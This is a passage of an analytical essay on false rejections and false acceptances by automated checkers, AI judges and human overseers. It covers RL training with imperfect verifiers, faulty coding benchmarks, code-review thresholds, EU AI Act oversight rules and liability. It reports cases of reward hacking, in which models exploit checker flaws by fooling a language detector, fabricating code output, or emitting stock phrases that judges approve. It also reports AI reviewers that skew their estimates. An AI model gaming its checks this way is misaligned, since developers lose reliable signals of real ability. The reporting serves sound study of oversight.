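Rad and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that random errors slow training without changing the final result, so a developer could make up for them with more computation. The evidence is mixed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small models on school maths and found that the loss of accuracy persisted when the models made many more attempts per problem, although that isn't the same as training for longer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. But such errors also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed, as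 it usually is, or if the developer penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, a common safeguard.

The effect of wrong verdicts also depends on how they are spread. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), reversing every verdict in a random 20% of groups of attempts lowered a model's coding score by less than one percentage point, though the margin of error allows a loss of nearly three. Reversing the verdicts on a random 10% of individual attempts lowered the best score by 3.6 points, from 90.0% to 86.4%, in a comparison with only two runs. Reversing a whole group sends one update in exactly the wrong direction but leaves the comparisons in other groups intact, while reversing verdicts on individual attempts can spoil the comparisons in most groups.

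### Which error costs more at the same gap

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false rejections did less damage than false acceptances at the same gap of 0.3. The advantage formula suggests why, and also that the order can reverse. With eight attempts per group on a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, a checker whose only fault is a 70% false rejection rate gives correct attempts an average advantage 0.75 higher than wrong ones. If its only fault is a 70% false acceptance rate, the difference is 0.60. For a problem that the model solves 87% of the time, the two figures swap.

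This happens because a falsely rejected attempt gets a larger penalty when most attempts are correct. If all eight attempts are correct, a perfect checker gives them the same reward, and they don't change the model. If the checker rejects one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, which strongly pushes the model away from a correct answer. Rad and colleagues' analysis of late training also fits this explanation. In their analysis, the model's remaining errors shrink with the square of training time if the checker makes no false rejections, but only in proportion to training time if it makes some. False rejections should therefore do less harm on problems the model usually fails than on those it usually solves.

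### When the style of an answer affects the verdict

The derivation assumed that a and b are the same for all answers. If a checker accepts a plainly worded correct answer 60% of the time and a plausible wrong one 70% of the time, the wrong one earns more. Suppose a model can answer in two styles:

| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 80% | 40% |
| Correct answers accepted | 60% | 90% |
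| Wrong answers accepted | 10% | 70% |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Training will move the model towards the polished style and halve its accuracy, but the checker's average error rates don't reveal this. If the model starts by using both styles equally, the checker rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 55% of wrong ones. It therefore still accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones (70% against 55%), a gap of 0.15.

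Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers using deliberately faulty checkers. One checker rejected correct answers that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting. The models dropped the formatting and then caught up with models trained on perfect verdicts. Another checker rejected every answer in English, so its false rejection rate started near 100%. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3 learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than they would have otherwise.

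False acceptances did more lasting damage than false rejections, because a model can learn to avoid a style that the checker wrongly rejects, while training keeps reinforcing a style that is always rewarded. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", the models learned to write code-like text and make up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

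However, avoiding a rejected style can make a model less useful. If a model answers in Chinese because its checker rejects fewer Chinese answers, it is less useful to someone who reads only English, and a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the change.

### When the checker rejects every correct attempt

If every attempt in a group gets a reward of 0, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time and makes eight attempts. With a perfect checker, all eight get a reward of 0 in 17% of groups. If the checker randomly rejects 40% of correct answers, this rises to 36%.

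More attempts would help in that case, but not if the checker can't recognise the right answer at all. For example, the answer key might give "x > 2" while every correct attempt gives the interval "(2, ∞)". The model then makes no progress on that problem, however often it is right. If the checker also accepts a wrong attempt, that attempt is the only one in the group to be rewarded. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in one subject, the model can't learn anything in that subject.

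False rejections tend to cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of groups of eight attempts in which the correlation between checking failures in the same group was 0.53, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. Some of this clustering may only reflect the difficulty of the problems. In another study they cite, a checker without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A model also produces the fewest correct attempts on the hardest problems.

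### How often checkers reject correct answers

The error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected vary greatly with the kind of checker.

| Checker | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, on a set of 500 maths problems | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on the same problems | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

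The third checker checked different material, including wrong answers that researchers made by altering correct ones. The rate of wrong rejections also depends on the subject. In one study, rule-based checkers rejected 7–14% of correct maths answers but 42–65% of correct answers to general science questions.

Many false rejections have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning and gave the rewrites to four rule-based checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For the default version of one widely used checker, 93.0% of the failures came from spaces, line breaks and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Rates in training would differ, because models don't produce all these variants equally often.

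Making a checker more lenient can cause it to accept wrong answers. One of Xin's four checkers allowed answers to differ from the key by one part in 10,000. It therefore accepted every off-by-one answer it could process when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct number was smaller.

The best-known figure for false rejections comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which a model answered a large collection of maths problems and a rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of its answers. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, and when the researchers checked 200 of these by hand, 199 were. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false rejection rate, although the paper's summary describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The most common causes of these mistakes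 were differences in language, such as words in the answer, followed by formatting and notation.

Xu and colleagues also measured how many problems these errors made useless for training. Early on, the checker found no correct attempt for 50% of problems, while a language model found none for 35%. So nearly a third of the problems for which the checker found no correct attempt had at least one.

### What correcting the errors gains

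TinyV itself is a small language model that takes a second look at every answer the rules reject. It adds about 6% to training time. Xu and colleagues trained two models with and without it:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
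| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

The average gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points depend heavily on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to check. Without it, the gains fall to 0.2 and 1.6 points. The rules had also already rejected correct answers to the training problems, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary collection. However, a rule-based checker graded the other three tests and may have rejected some correct answers from the models trained with TinyV, which were under less pressure to write in the form the rules accept.

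A developer can also leave the checker as it is and adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the key says 1/3. If the error rates are known, one correction is:

corrected reward = (reward − b) / (1 − a − b)

The corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as it would with a perfect checker. If the checker rejects 40% of correct answers (a) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (b), an acceptance is worth 1.8 and a rejection −0.2, so a correct answer averages 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1. Correct answers that are rejected still count as failures, and the rewards vary more as the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers shrinks. In GRPO, the correction has to come after the step that compares attempts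 within a group, because that step would otherwise cancel it.

A second correction needs only the false rejection rate, which the developer can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejections to a small language model. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when Cai and colleagues had deliberately made the checker reject certain formats. With real checkers, the gains from correction were 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates both error rates and corrects for them, and gained up to 6.7 points on maths. But in another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the second correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. The formulas assume that errors don't depend on the question, but these errors do.

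These gains are also hard to generalise. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on the 500 maths problems with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one reason may be that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. A gain for this model on those problems is therefore weak evidence that a checker is good.

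### The case for over-sensitive checks in training

Some AI developers deliberately accept a high false rejection rate in training. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built an AI code reviewer. When training models to write code, OpenAI prioritises catching as many potential mistakes as possible and accepts over-sensitive checks. For the reviewer that people use, it prioritises avoiding false alarms, because users who get too many stop using the reviewer. Training checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such checks may become overly cautious or stylised. They report no experiment comparing more and less sensitive checks in training.

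Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also treat false acceptance as the more important error in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. They had one model solve a coding or logic problem, a second copy criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by about 14 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions. This was mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, while false rejections hardly changed. In one case, a program had to build a tree with n points whose branches added up to a given sum. The judge first accepted a program that allowed any sum of at least n. After the critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, the judge tried three points with a sum of 3, found that the minimum was 5 and rejected the program.

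Elasky and colleagues argue that rewarding bad answers teaches a model to do bad work, whereas false rejections mostly withhold reward from good work. Under GRPO, this holds when the checker rejects every attempt in a group. But if it accepts some attempts and rejects others, a rejected correct attempt gets the same negative advantage as a rejected wrong one. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the verdicts in their experiment.

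Strictness is most justified when a model can discover what makes the checker accept wrong answers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an AI judge tended to approve answers with stock openings, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Plesner and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they replaced code tests with AI judges. Both judges wrongly rejected less than 10% of correct programs, but the weaker one accepted more wrong programs. The model trained with the weaker judge reached a best score of 70.4%, compared with 87.1% for the stronger judge and 90.0% for real tests, although each judge had only one run. False acceptances are less harmful when the model can't exploit them. In another study in the review, incomplete code tests inflated rewards in training but did not affect accuracy on new problems.

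Extra strictness is worthwhile only if it prevents enough false acceptances. Overseers A and B, from the earlier signal detection example, were equally good at telling correct work from flawed work, but B rejected more readily. A's gap is 0.77 and B's is 0.64, so B would give a weaker training signal if its errors didn't depend on style. The gap is largest (0.78) when the threshold is at the midpoint. In an extreme case, Elasky and colleagues' original instructions encouraged the judge to be sceptical, and false rejections rose greatly with no comparable fall in false acceptances.

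An over-sensitive check also has to accept some correct attempts at each problem, and it should reject only styles that the developer can do without. A code checker that rejects some working programs at random will mostly slow training. One that rejects working programs unless they have extensive error handling will teach the model to add error handling everywhere, the kind of cautious style that Trębacz and colleagues warn about. And if strict rules lead developers to leave out problems whose answers are hard to check, the model gets no practice on them. In Xu and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on easily checked problems, compared with 58.6% after training on harder-to-check ones with the same rules.

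### Benchmarks that fail working code

When a benchmark rejects a correct answer, it lowers the model's score even though the model is no less capable. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. The audit found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict, requiring details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

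The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be others among those it didn't audit. OpenAI also concluded that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its problems or solutions in training. The two faults probably make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original solution can supply the unmentioned function name and pass, while a model that works out an equally good solution of its own fails.

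OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it has since audited that benchmark for faults too. Faulty tests matter more as scores rise. If the tests for 15% of a benchmark's problems reject every working solution, a model that can solve 30% of the problems would score 25.5%, and only 6% of its failures would be false rejections. A model that can solve 95% would score about 81%, and 74% of its failures would be false rejections. Further progress would then barely raise the score, and developers who studied the failures to find the model's weaknesses would mostly find faults in the benchmark.

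Scores on maths benchmarks also depend on how answers are checked. The same checker gave different verdicts on half of Xin's rewritten answers under two different settings, and Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the method of extracting the final answer changed scores by up to 10 points. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same checker with the same settings.

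Tests can also make a model look better than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems. For 28.5% of them, an AI attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Correcting only the tests that are too strict would therefore make scores too high.

Project maintainers can judge whether a change is good enough to use, but they also reject some acceptable work. In a 2026 study, the research organisation METR therefore had maintainers judge AI-written changes alongside human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The merged changes are a control, because the share of them that maintainers reject indicates how often they reject acceptable work. If maintainers approved 40% of the AI's changes and 80% of the merged human ones, for example, the AI's changes would be half as likely to be approved as work that had already met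 the project's standard. The raw 40% approval rate would make the AI look worse than that. The control is imperfect, since a project's standards may have changed since it merged the human work, and some of that work may have been faulty.

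## How to weigh false rejections against false acceptances

An overseer can avoid all false rejections by accepting every output, or all false acceptances by rejecting every output. How strict the overseer should be between these extremes depends on how likely an output is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The threshold for rejecting

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, R the cost of a false rejection and A the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting the output is a mistake only if it is correct, so rejection costs (1 − p) × R on average. Accepting it is a mistake only if it is wrong, so acceptance costs p × A. Rejection is cheaper when

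p × A > (1 − p) × R

which rearranges to

p > R / (R + A)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the overseer should reject an output that is more likely to be wrong than right. If a false acceptance is 15 times as harmful as a false rejection, the overseer should reject any output with more than a 1/16 (6.25%) chance of being wrong, even one that is 93% likely to be correct. Most rejections so close to the threshold will be false, but rejecting still does less harm on average than accepting.

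Correct decisions can have downsides too. Rejecting a flawed report, for example, means someone has to write a better one. R is therefore how much worse it is to reject a correct output than to accept it, and A is how much worse it is to accept a flawed output than to reject it. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) derives the rule in this general form for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. A doctor should treat the patient as having the condition if its probability exceeds 38.1% when the assumed chance of a stroke is 2.5%, but only 21.8% when it is 5.5%. These thresholds imply that missing the condition is 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm in the first case and 3.6 times as bad in the second.

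The rule also determines the best criterion (c) for an overseer with a given sensitivity (d'). In the bell-curve model from the first section, an output that lies a distance x beyond the midpoint has its odds of being flawed multiplied by e to the power d'x. Setting the resulting odds equal to R/A gives:

best c = ln[(R × share correct) / (A × share flawed)] / d'

The two overseers in that section had the same d' of 2.47 but criteria of −0.24 and −0.82. If 90% of outputs are correct, the first criterion is best when a false acceptance is about 16 times as bad as a false rejection, and the second when it is about 68 times as bad. If half are correct, the ratios fall to 1.8 and 7.6. Whether the second overseer is too suspicious therefore depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection and on the share of outputs that are correct.

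A decision threshold depends on both costs. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests small language models on this. In one example, a model decides whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a preventable dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support when the chance of a dropout is at least 9.1%. In another version, the prompt leaves out the cost of unnecessary support, and the right response is to estimate the probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide. If an organisation tells its overseers how bad a missed error would be but not what a false rejection costs, they can't work out a threshold either.

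### How the share of correct outputs changes the answer

Suppose an overseer rejects 99% of flawed outputs and 10% of correct ones. The table shows what happens when this overseer reviews 1,000 outputs.

| Correct outputs | Flawed outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken | Review pays if A/R is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 50 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 950 | 49.5 | 95 | 66% | 1.9 |
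| 990 | 9.9 | 99 | 91% | 10 |
| 999 | 1.0 | 99.9 | 99% | 101 |

The last column compares review with accepting everything unchecked. When 990 outputs are correct, review prevents 9.9 false acceptances and causes 99 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does more than 10 times as much harm as a false rejection. The threshold rule gives the same answer, because a rejected output has a 9% chance of being flawed, and 9% is the threshold when A is 10 times R.

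This leaves out the cost of review. If checking one output costs a tenth as much as a false rejection, checking 1,000 of them costs as much as 100 false rejections, and the break-even ratio rises from 10 to about 20. The ratio would also rise to about 20 if review were free but the overseer caught only half of the flawed outputs, which could happen if a better AI makes fewer but subtler mistakes.

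An overseer whose strictness was sensible for last year's AI can therefore do net harm when checking this year's, even if the overseer is no worse at the job. Tests can hide this problem because they often contain equal numbers of correct and flawed outputs. With that mix, only 9% of rejections in the table are mistaken.

### What extra suspicion costs

The experiment on procedural traces, in which AI overseers checked restaurant recommendations, provides real numbers for this calculation. *Beyond Accuracy* applies it to 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. At the error rates given earlier, overseers who saw no trace would accept 7 flawed recommendations and reject 195 correct ones. With a detailed trace, they would accept no flawed recommendations and reject 300 correct ones. If each mistake counts as one unit of harm, adding the trace raises the total from 202 to 300.

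The trace prevents 7 false acceptances and causes 105 more false rejections, which gives the break-even ratio of 15 mentioned earlier. This ratio is uncertain because it rests on only about four missed recommendations. The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.6%, which would put the ratio between 6 and 55. The ratio of 15 also assumes that half the recommendations are correct. If 95% were correct and the error rates stayed the same, the trace would prevent 0.7 false acceptances and cause about 200 more false rejections, a ratio of 285.

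One way to set an AI overseer's threshold is to tell it what each kind of mistake costs. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Policies Change Probabilities* with four AI code reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The reviewers judged pairs of proposed code changes, one that had passed its tests and one that had failed. They estimated each change's probability of failure, then accepted or rejected it. Some prompts gave both mistakes the same cost and set the threshold at 50%. Others made a false acceptance 10 times as costly as a false rejection and set the threshold at 9.1% to match.

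The estimates differed by 14–17 percentage points on average between the two prompts, though they should have stayed the same, because how harmful a mistake would be has no bearing on whether code works. Part of this difference was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers it was clearly larger than that. Three reviewers gave lower estimates on average under the stricter policy, which partly defeated the policy's purpose. When a second model had found no problem with a change, Mistral's reviewer gave the threshold itself as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases.

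The reviewers' own decisions were worse than rejecting everything. When a false rejection costs 1 and a false acceptance costs 10, rejecting both changes in a pair always costs 1, while the reviewers' decisions cost between 1.4 and 3.7 per pair. Kudum and colleagues recommend asking reviewers for the probability without mentioning costs, then applying the threshold in ordinary code. A system built this way also used the second model's estimate. When the two errors cost the same, it accepted 58–68% of the changes and cost 0.69–0.85 per pair, but at the 10:1 ratio it accepted nothing.

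This is partly a result of the test's even mix. Accepting a change at 10:1 requires odds of more than 10 to 1 that it works. The test starts at even odds, so the reviewer's evidence has to raise them the whole way. If nine in ten changes worked, the odds would start at 9 to 1 and slightly favourable evidence would be enough. But when only half the changes work, the reviewers could not separate good changes from bad ones well enough to justify accepting any. The organisation cannot fix that by choosing a different threshold and would need better evidence, such as more tests.

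### OpenAI's formula for showing a finding

An AI code reviewer can also leave comments for a developer instead of blocking a change. A comment that reports a bug in correct code is a mild form of false rejection, because the developer can dismiss it. In their account of OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the expected value of showing a finding:

P(finding is correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(finding is incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

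Unlike the threshold rule, this includes the time a person spends checking the finding, which is the same whether or not the finding turns out to be right. The value is positive when

P(finding is correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to 20 lost minutes by interrupting the developer and reducing trust in the reviewer. A possible bug that would take 10 hours to deal with later is worth reporting if it has at least a 5% chance of being real (30/620). If it would take only half an hour, the chance has to be at least 60% (30/50). A comment that would save five minutes isn't worth showing even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes 10. Trębacz and colleagues' example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook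 fits this last case.

OpenAI chose settings that find somewhat fewer real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy, so its effect depends on both what it can detect and how people use it. If a reviewer finds 90% of bugs but developers read only half of its comments, they learn of 45% of the bugs. If it finds 70% and they read 90% of its comments, they learn of 63%. The formula doesn't fully account for this effect because it values each finding separately, while the harm from one more false alarm probably grows with the number a developer has already seen.

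At OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which is some evidence that the comments are useful. But Trębacz and colleagues don't report how developers responded to a noisier version, so the claim that noise would drive developers away rests on experience. They call their balance between false alarms and missed problems "an opinionated guess" and let developers adjust it, from showing only the most critical and certain problems to showing as many as possible. A reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run code found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change.

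### The argument for "when in doubt, reject"

A simpler policy is to reject an output whenever there is doubt about it. The argument for this policy has four premises:

1. A false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection.
2. Rejecting an output leaves things in a safe state.
3. People or AI systems can redo rejected work cheaply.
4. Rejecting more often doesn't change how people behave.

Even if all four are true, they don't determine how much doubt justifies rejecting an output. If A is 15 times R, the overseer should accept an output despite a 3% chance that it is wrong. Almost every output is open to some doubt, so an overseer who followed the policy literally would reject nearly everything.

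The first premise is most convincing when accepting an output triggers an action. A faulty software update can corrupt thousands of customers' records, while rejecting a good update may take up an engineer's afternoon. The harm from a faulty update also falls on people who had no say in the decision. But the premise compares a single false acceptance with a single false rejection, and a strict overseer makes many more false rejections than false acceptances. When 99% of outputs were correct in the earlier table, the overseer made ten false rejections for every false acceptance it prevented, so a false acceptance would have to be more than ten times as harmful as a false rejection to justify that strictness.

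One argument for the second premise is that rejection usually preserves a situation people already know how to live with. If an overseer rejects a software update, the old version still runs, and its users know how to work around its faults. But if the update would have closed a security hole, the hole stays open. Rejection may also lead to a worse replacement. The managers who overruled a hiring test, for example, hired other people, who tended to leave sooner.

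Generative AI has made the third premise more plausible, because it can often produce a second attempt in seconds for very little money. But someone has to review that attempt too, and a new attempt doesn't help if the overseer objects to the same thing each time. In the hardware study, for instance, the AI reviewers rarely changed their verdict on a module.

Repeated attempts also give flawed work more chances to get through. Suppose 90% of attempts are correct, the overseer catches 99% of the flawed ones, and the AI keeps trying until the overseer accepts something. If the overseer wrongly rejects 10% of correct attempts, 0.12% of accepted work is flawed. If it wrongly rejects 60%, 0.28% is flawed. The stricter overseer catches the same share of flawed attempts, but because it rejects more correct work, it reviews more flawed attempts for every attempt it accepts.

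The fourth premise holds best where nobody can get around the overseer. If a program blocks every rejected change and no one can override it, annoyed developers can't let a flawed change through. Most overseers depend on people's cooperation, though, and hospital staff and software developers are known to ignore alarms that are usually false. Even a small share of overrides can cancel the benefit of being stricter. If a stricter overseer catches 99% of flawed outputs instead of 90%, but people start overriding one in ten of its rejections at random, only about 89% of flawed outputs are stopped.

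### Three cases

These cases use invented costs to show how the threshold changes.

| Decision | Cost of a false rejection | Cost of a false acceptance | Reject if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let an AI agent permanently delete an old database | 1 hour of delay | 1,000 hours to rebuild it | 0.1% |
| Use an AI's draft of an internal memo | 30 minutes to write a new one | 5 minutes to correct it | 86% |
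| Act on an AI's warning of disease | A missed illness (10 units) | Unnecessary tests (1 unit) | 91% |

"When in doubt, reject" works well for a request to delete a database, because the data will still be there and someone can delete them tomorrow. The policy works less well if the agent asks for permission at every small step, since users may then approve requests without reading them. Rejections can also be irreversible. If a patient's place on a clinical trial expires at midnight, an overseer who rejects a correct recommendation to enrol them can't undo that in the morning.

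The first premise is false for the memo because correcting a poor draft takes less time than replacing a good one. An overseer who discards drafts at the first sign of a mistake wastes more time than one who corrects and uses them. The comparison would be very different if the text were a contract that the company was about to sign without anyone rereading it.

When an AI warns of disease, rejecting a correct warning is the dangerous mistake. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were correct. A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right 88% of the time. But if missing a case of sepsis is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, the doctor should dismiss an alert only if it is more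 than 91% likely to be wrong. These alerts are 88% likely to be wrong, so the doctor should investigate them. Dismissing and investigating are equally good choices when a missed case is about 7.3 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation (88/12).

A real ward would also have to count the effect of so many false alerts on the staff's attention. The sepsis model had the opposite fault too, giving no warning in two thirds of sepsis cases. If doctors treat the absence of an alert as an output meaning "no sepsis", wrongly accepting that output leads to the same missed illness as rejecting a correct alert. "When in doubt, reject" is then a contradictory policy for keeping a patient safe, because doctors would dismiss doubtful warnings but also distrust doubtful reassurance. The policy makes more sense if doctors who are in doubt choose whichever action would do less harm if it were a mistake,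 which for this patient means investigating in both cases.

### What the EU AI Act says about the two mistakes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The last requirement assumes that a safe state exists, much like the second premise above.

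The article contains an explicit warning against over-reliance but doesn't mention under-reliance or the harm from overriding a correct output. A lawyer might find an indirect duty to avoid these in the requirements that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities as well as its limitations, and to interpret its output correctly. Oversight also has to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which a false rejection can increase.

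Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. An organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt uses such as policing and border control. Suppose each person would catch 90% of wrong identifications and reject 10% of correct ones, independently of the other. Requiring both to confirm an identification raises the share of wrong ones caught to 99%, but also raises the share of correct ones rejected to 19%. This may well be a good trade where a wrong identification could lead to someone being detained.

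Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that measures against automation bias could lead overseers to discount AI outputs too much. Providers might have an incentive to encourage this, for instance by having the system display warnings that its results may be wrong, because such warnings would help show that they had complied. The mistaken overrides would then harm the organisation using the system and the people affected by its decisions.

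Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest a possible justification for the one-sided wording. Lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as the power to decide doesn't pass to machines. Under the threshold rule, deferring to the AI would then have a downside whether or not its output is correct. But the drafting history gives little explanation of why the Act names only automation bias, so this justification is a reconstruction of what lawmakers might have meant. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the Act's supporting technical standards to refer to research on all the relevant biases, including algorithm aversion.

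None of these requirements applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain systems in education and credit scoring, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including most AI-enabled medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

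### Which way liability pushes

A physician may be liable for following wrong advice from an AI or for ignoring correct advice. There are few real cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one such study, led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in the brain. When the description mentioned no AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share fell to half when an AI had also missed the bleed and rose to nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

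The radiologist's procedure also affects how people judge a wrong rejection. In a later study by some of the same researchers, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care if the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% if the radiologist had looked both before and after it. Looking twice may protect the radiologist better than the patient, because a radiologist anchored to the first reading would reject more correct warnings.

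Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State Health News that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. When the AI's warning is a false alarm, the patient bears the anxiety and unnecessary tests. In the threshold rule, the radiologist's own R is larger than the patient's, because it includes the risk of a lawsuit, while the radiologist's own A is smaller. A radiologist who weighs only their own R and A will dismiss too few warnings. It is unknown whether this has led to more unnecessary tests in practice, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the idea as an untested hypothesis.

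Liability doesn't favour accepting every kind of AI advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a physician who consulted an AI about a chemotherapy dose and whose patient then came to harm. The AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the physician either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the physician's decision was.

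| Participants | Standard advice, followed | Standard advice, rejected | Non-standard advice, followed | Non-standard advice, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to follow it. They rated following and rejecting non-standard advice similarly. Tacconelli and colleagues included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas juries usually decide such cases in the United States.

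A physician who rejects standard advice also departs from standard care, so the first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overruling the AI. Comparing the two middle columns is better, because the patient gets the non-standard dose in both, against the AI's advice in one and in line with it in the other. When the AI recommended that dose, US adults rated the treatment 0.42 points more reasonable and German physicians about 0.76 points more, while German adults' ratings didn't differ significantly.

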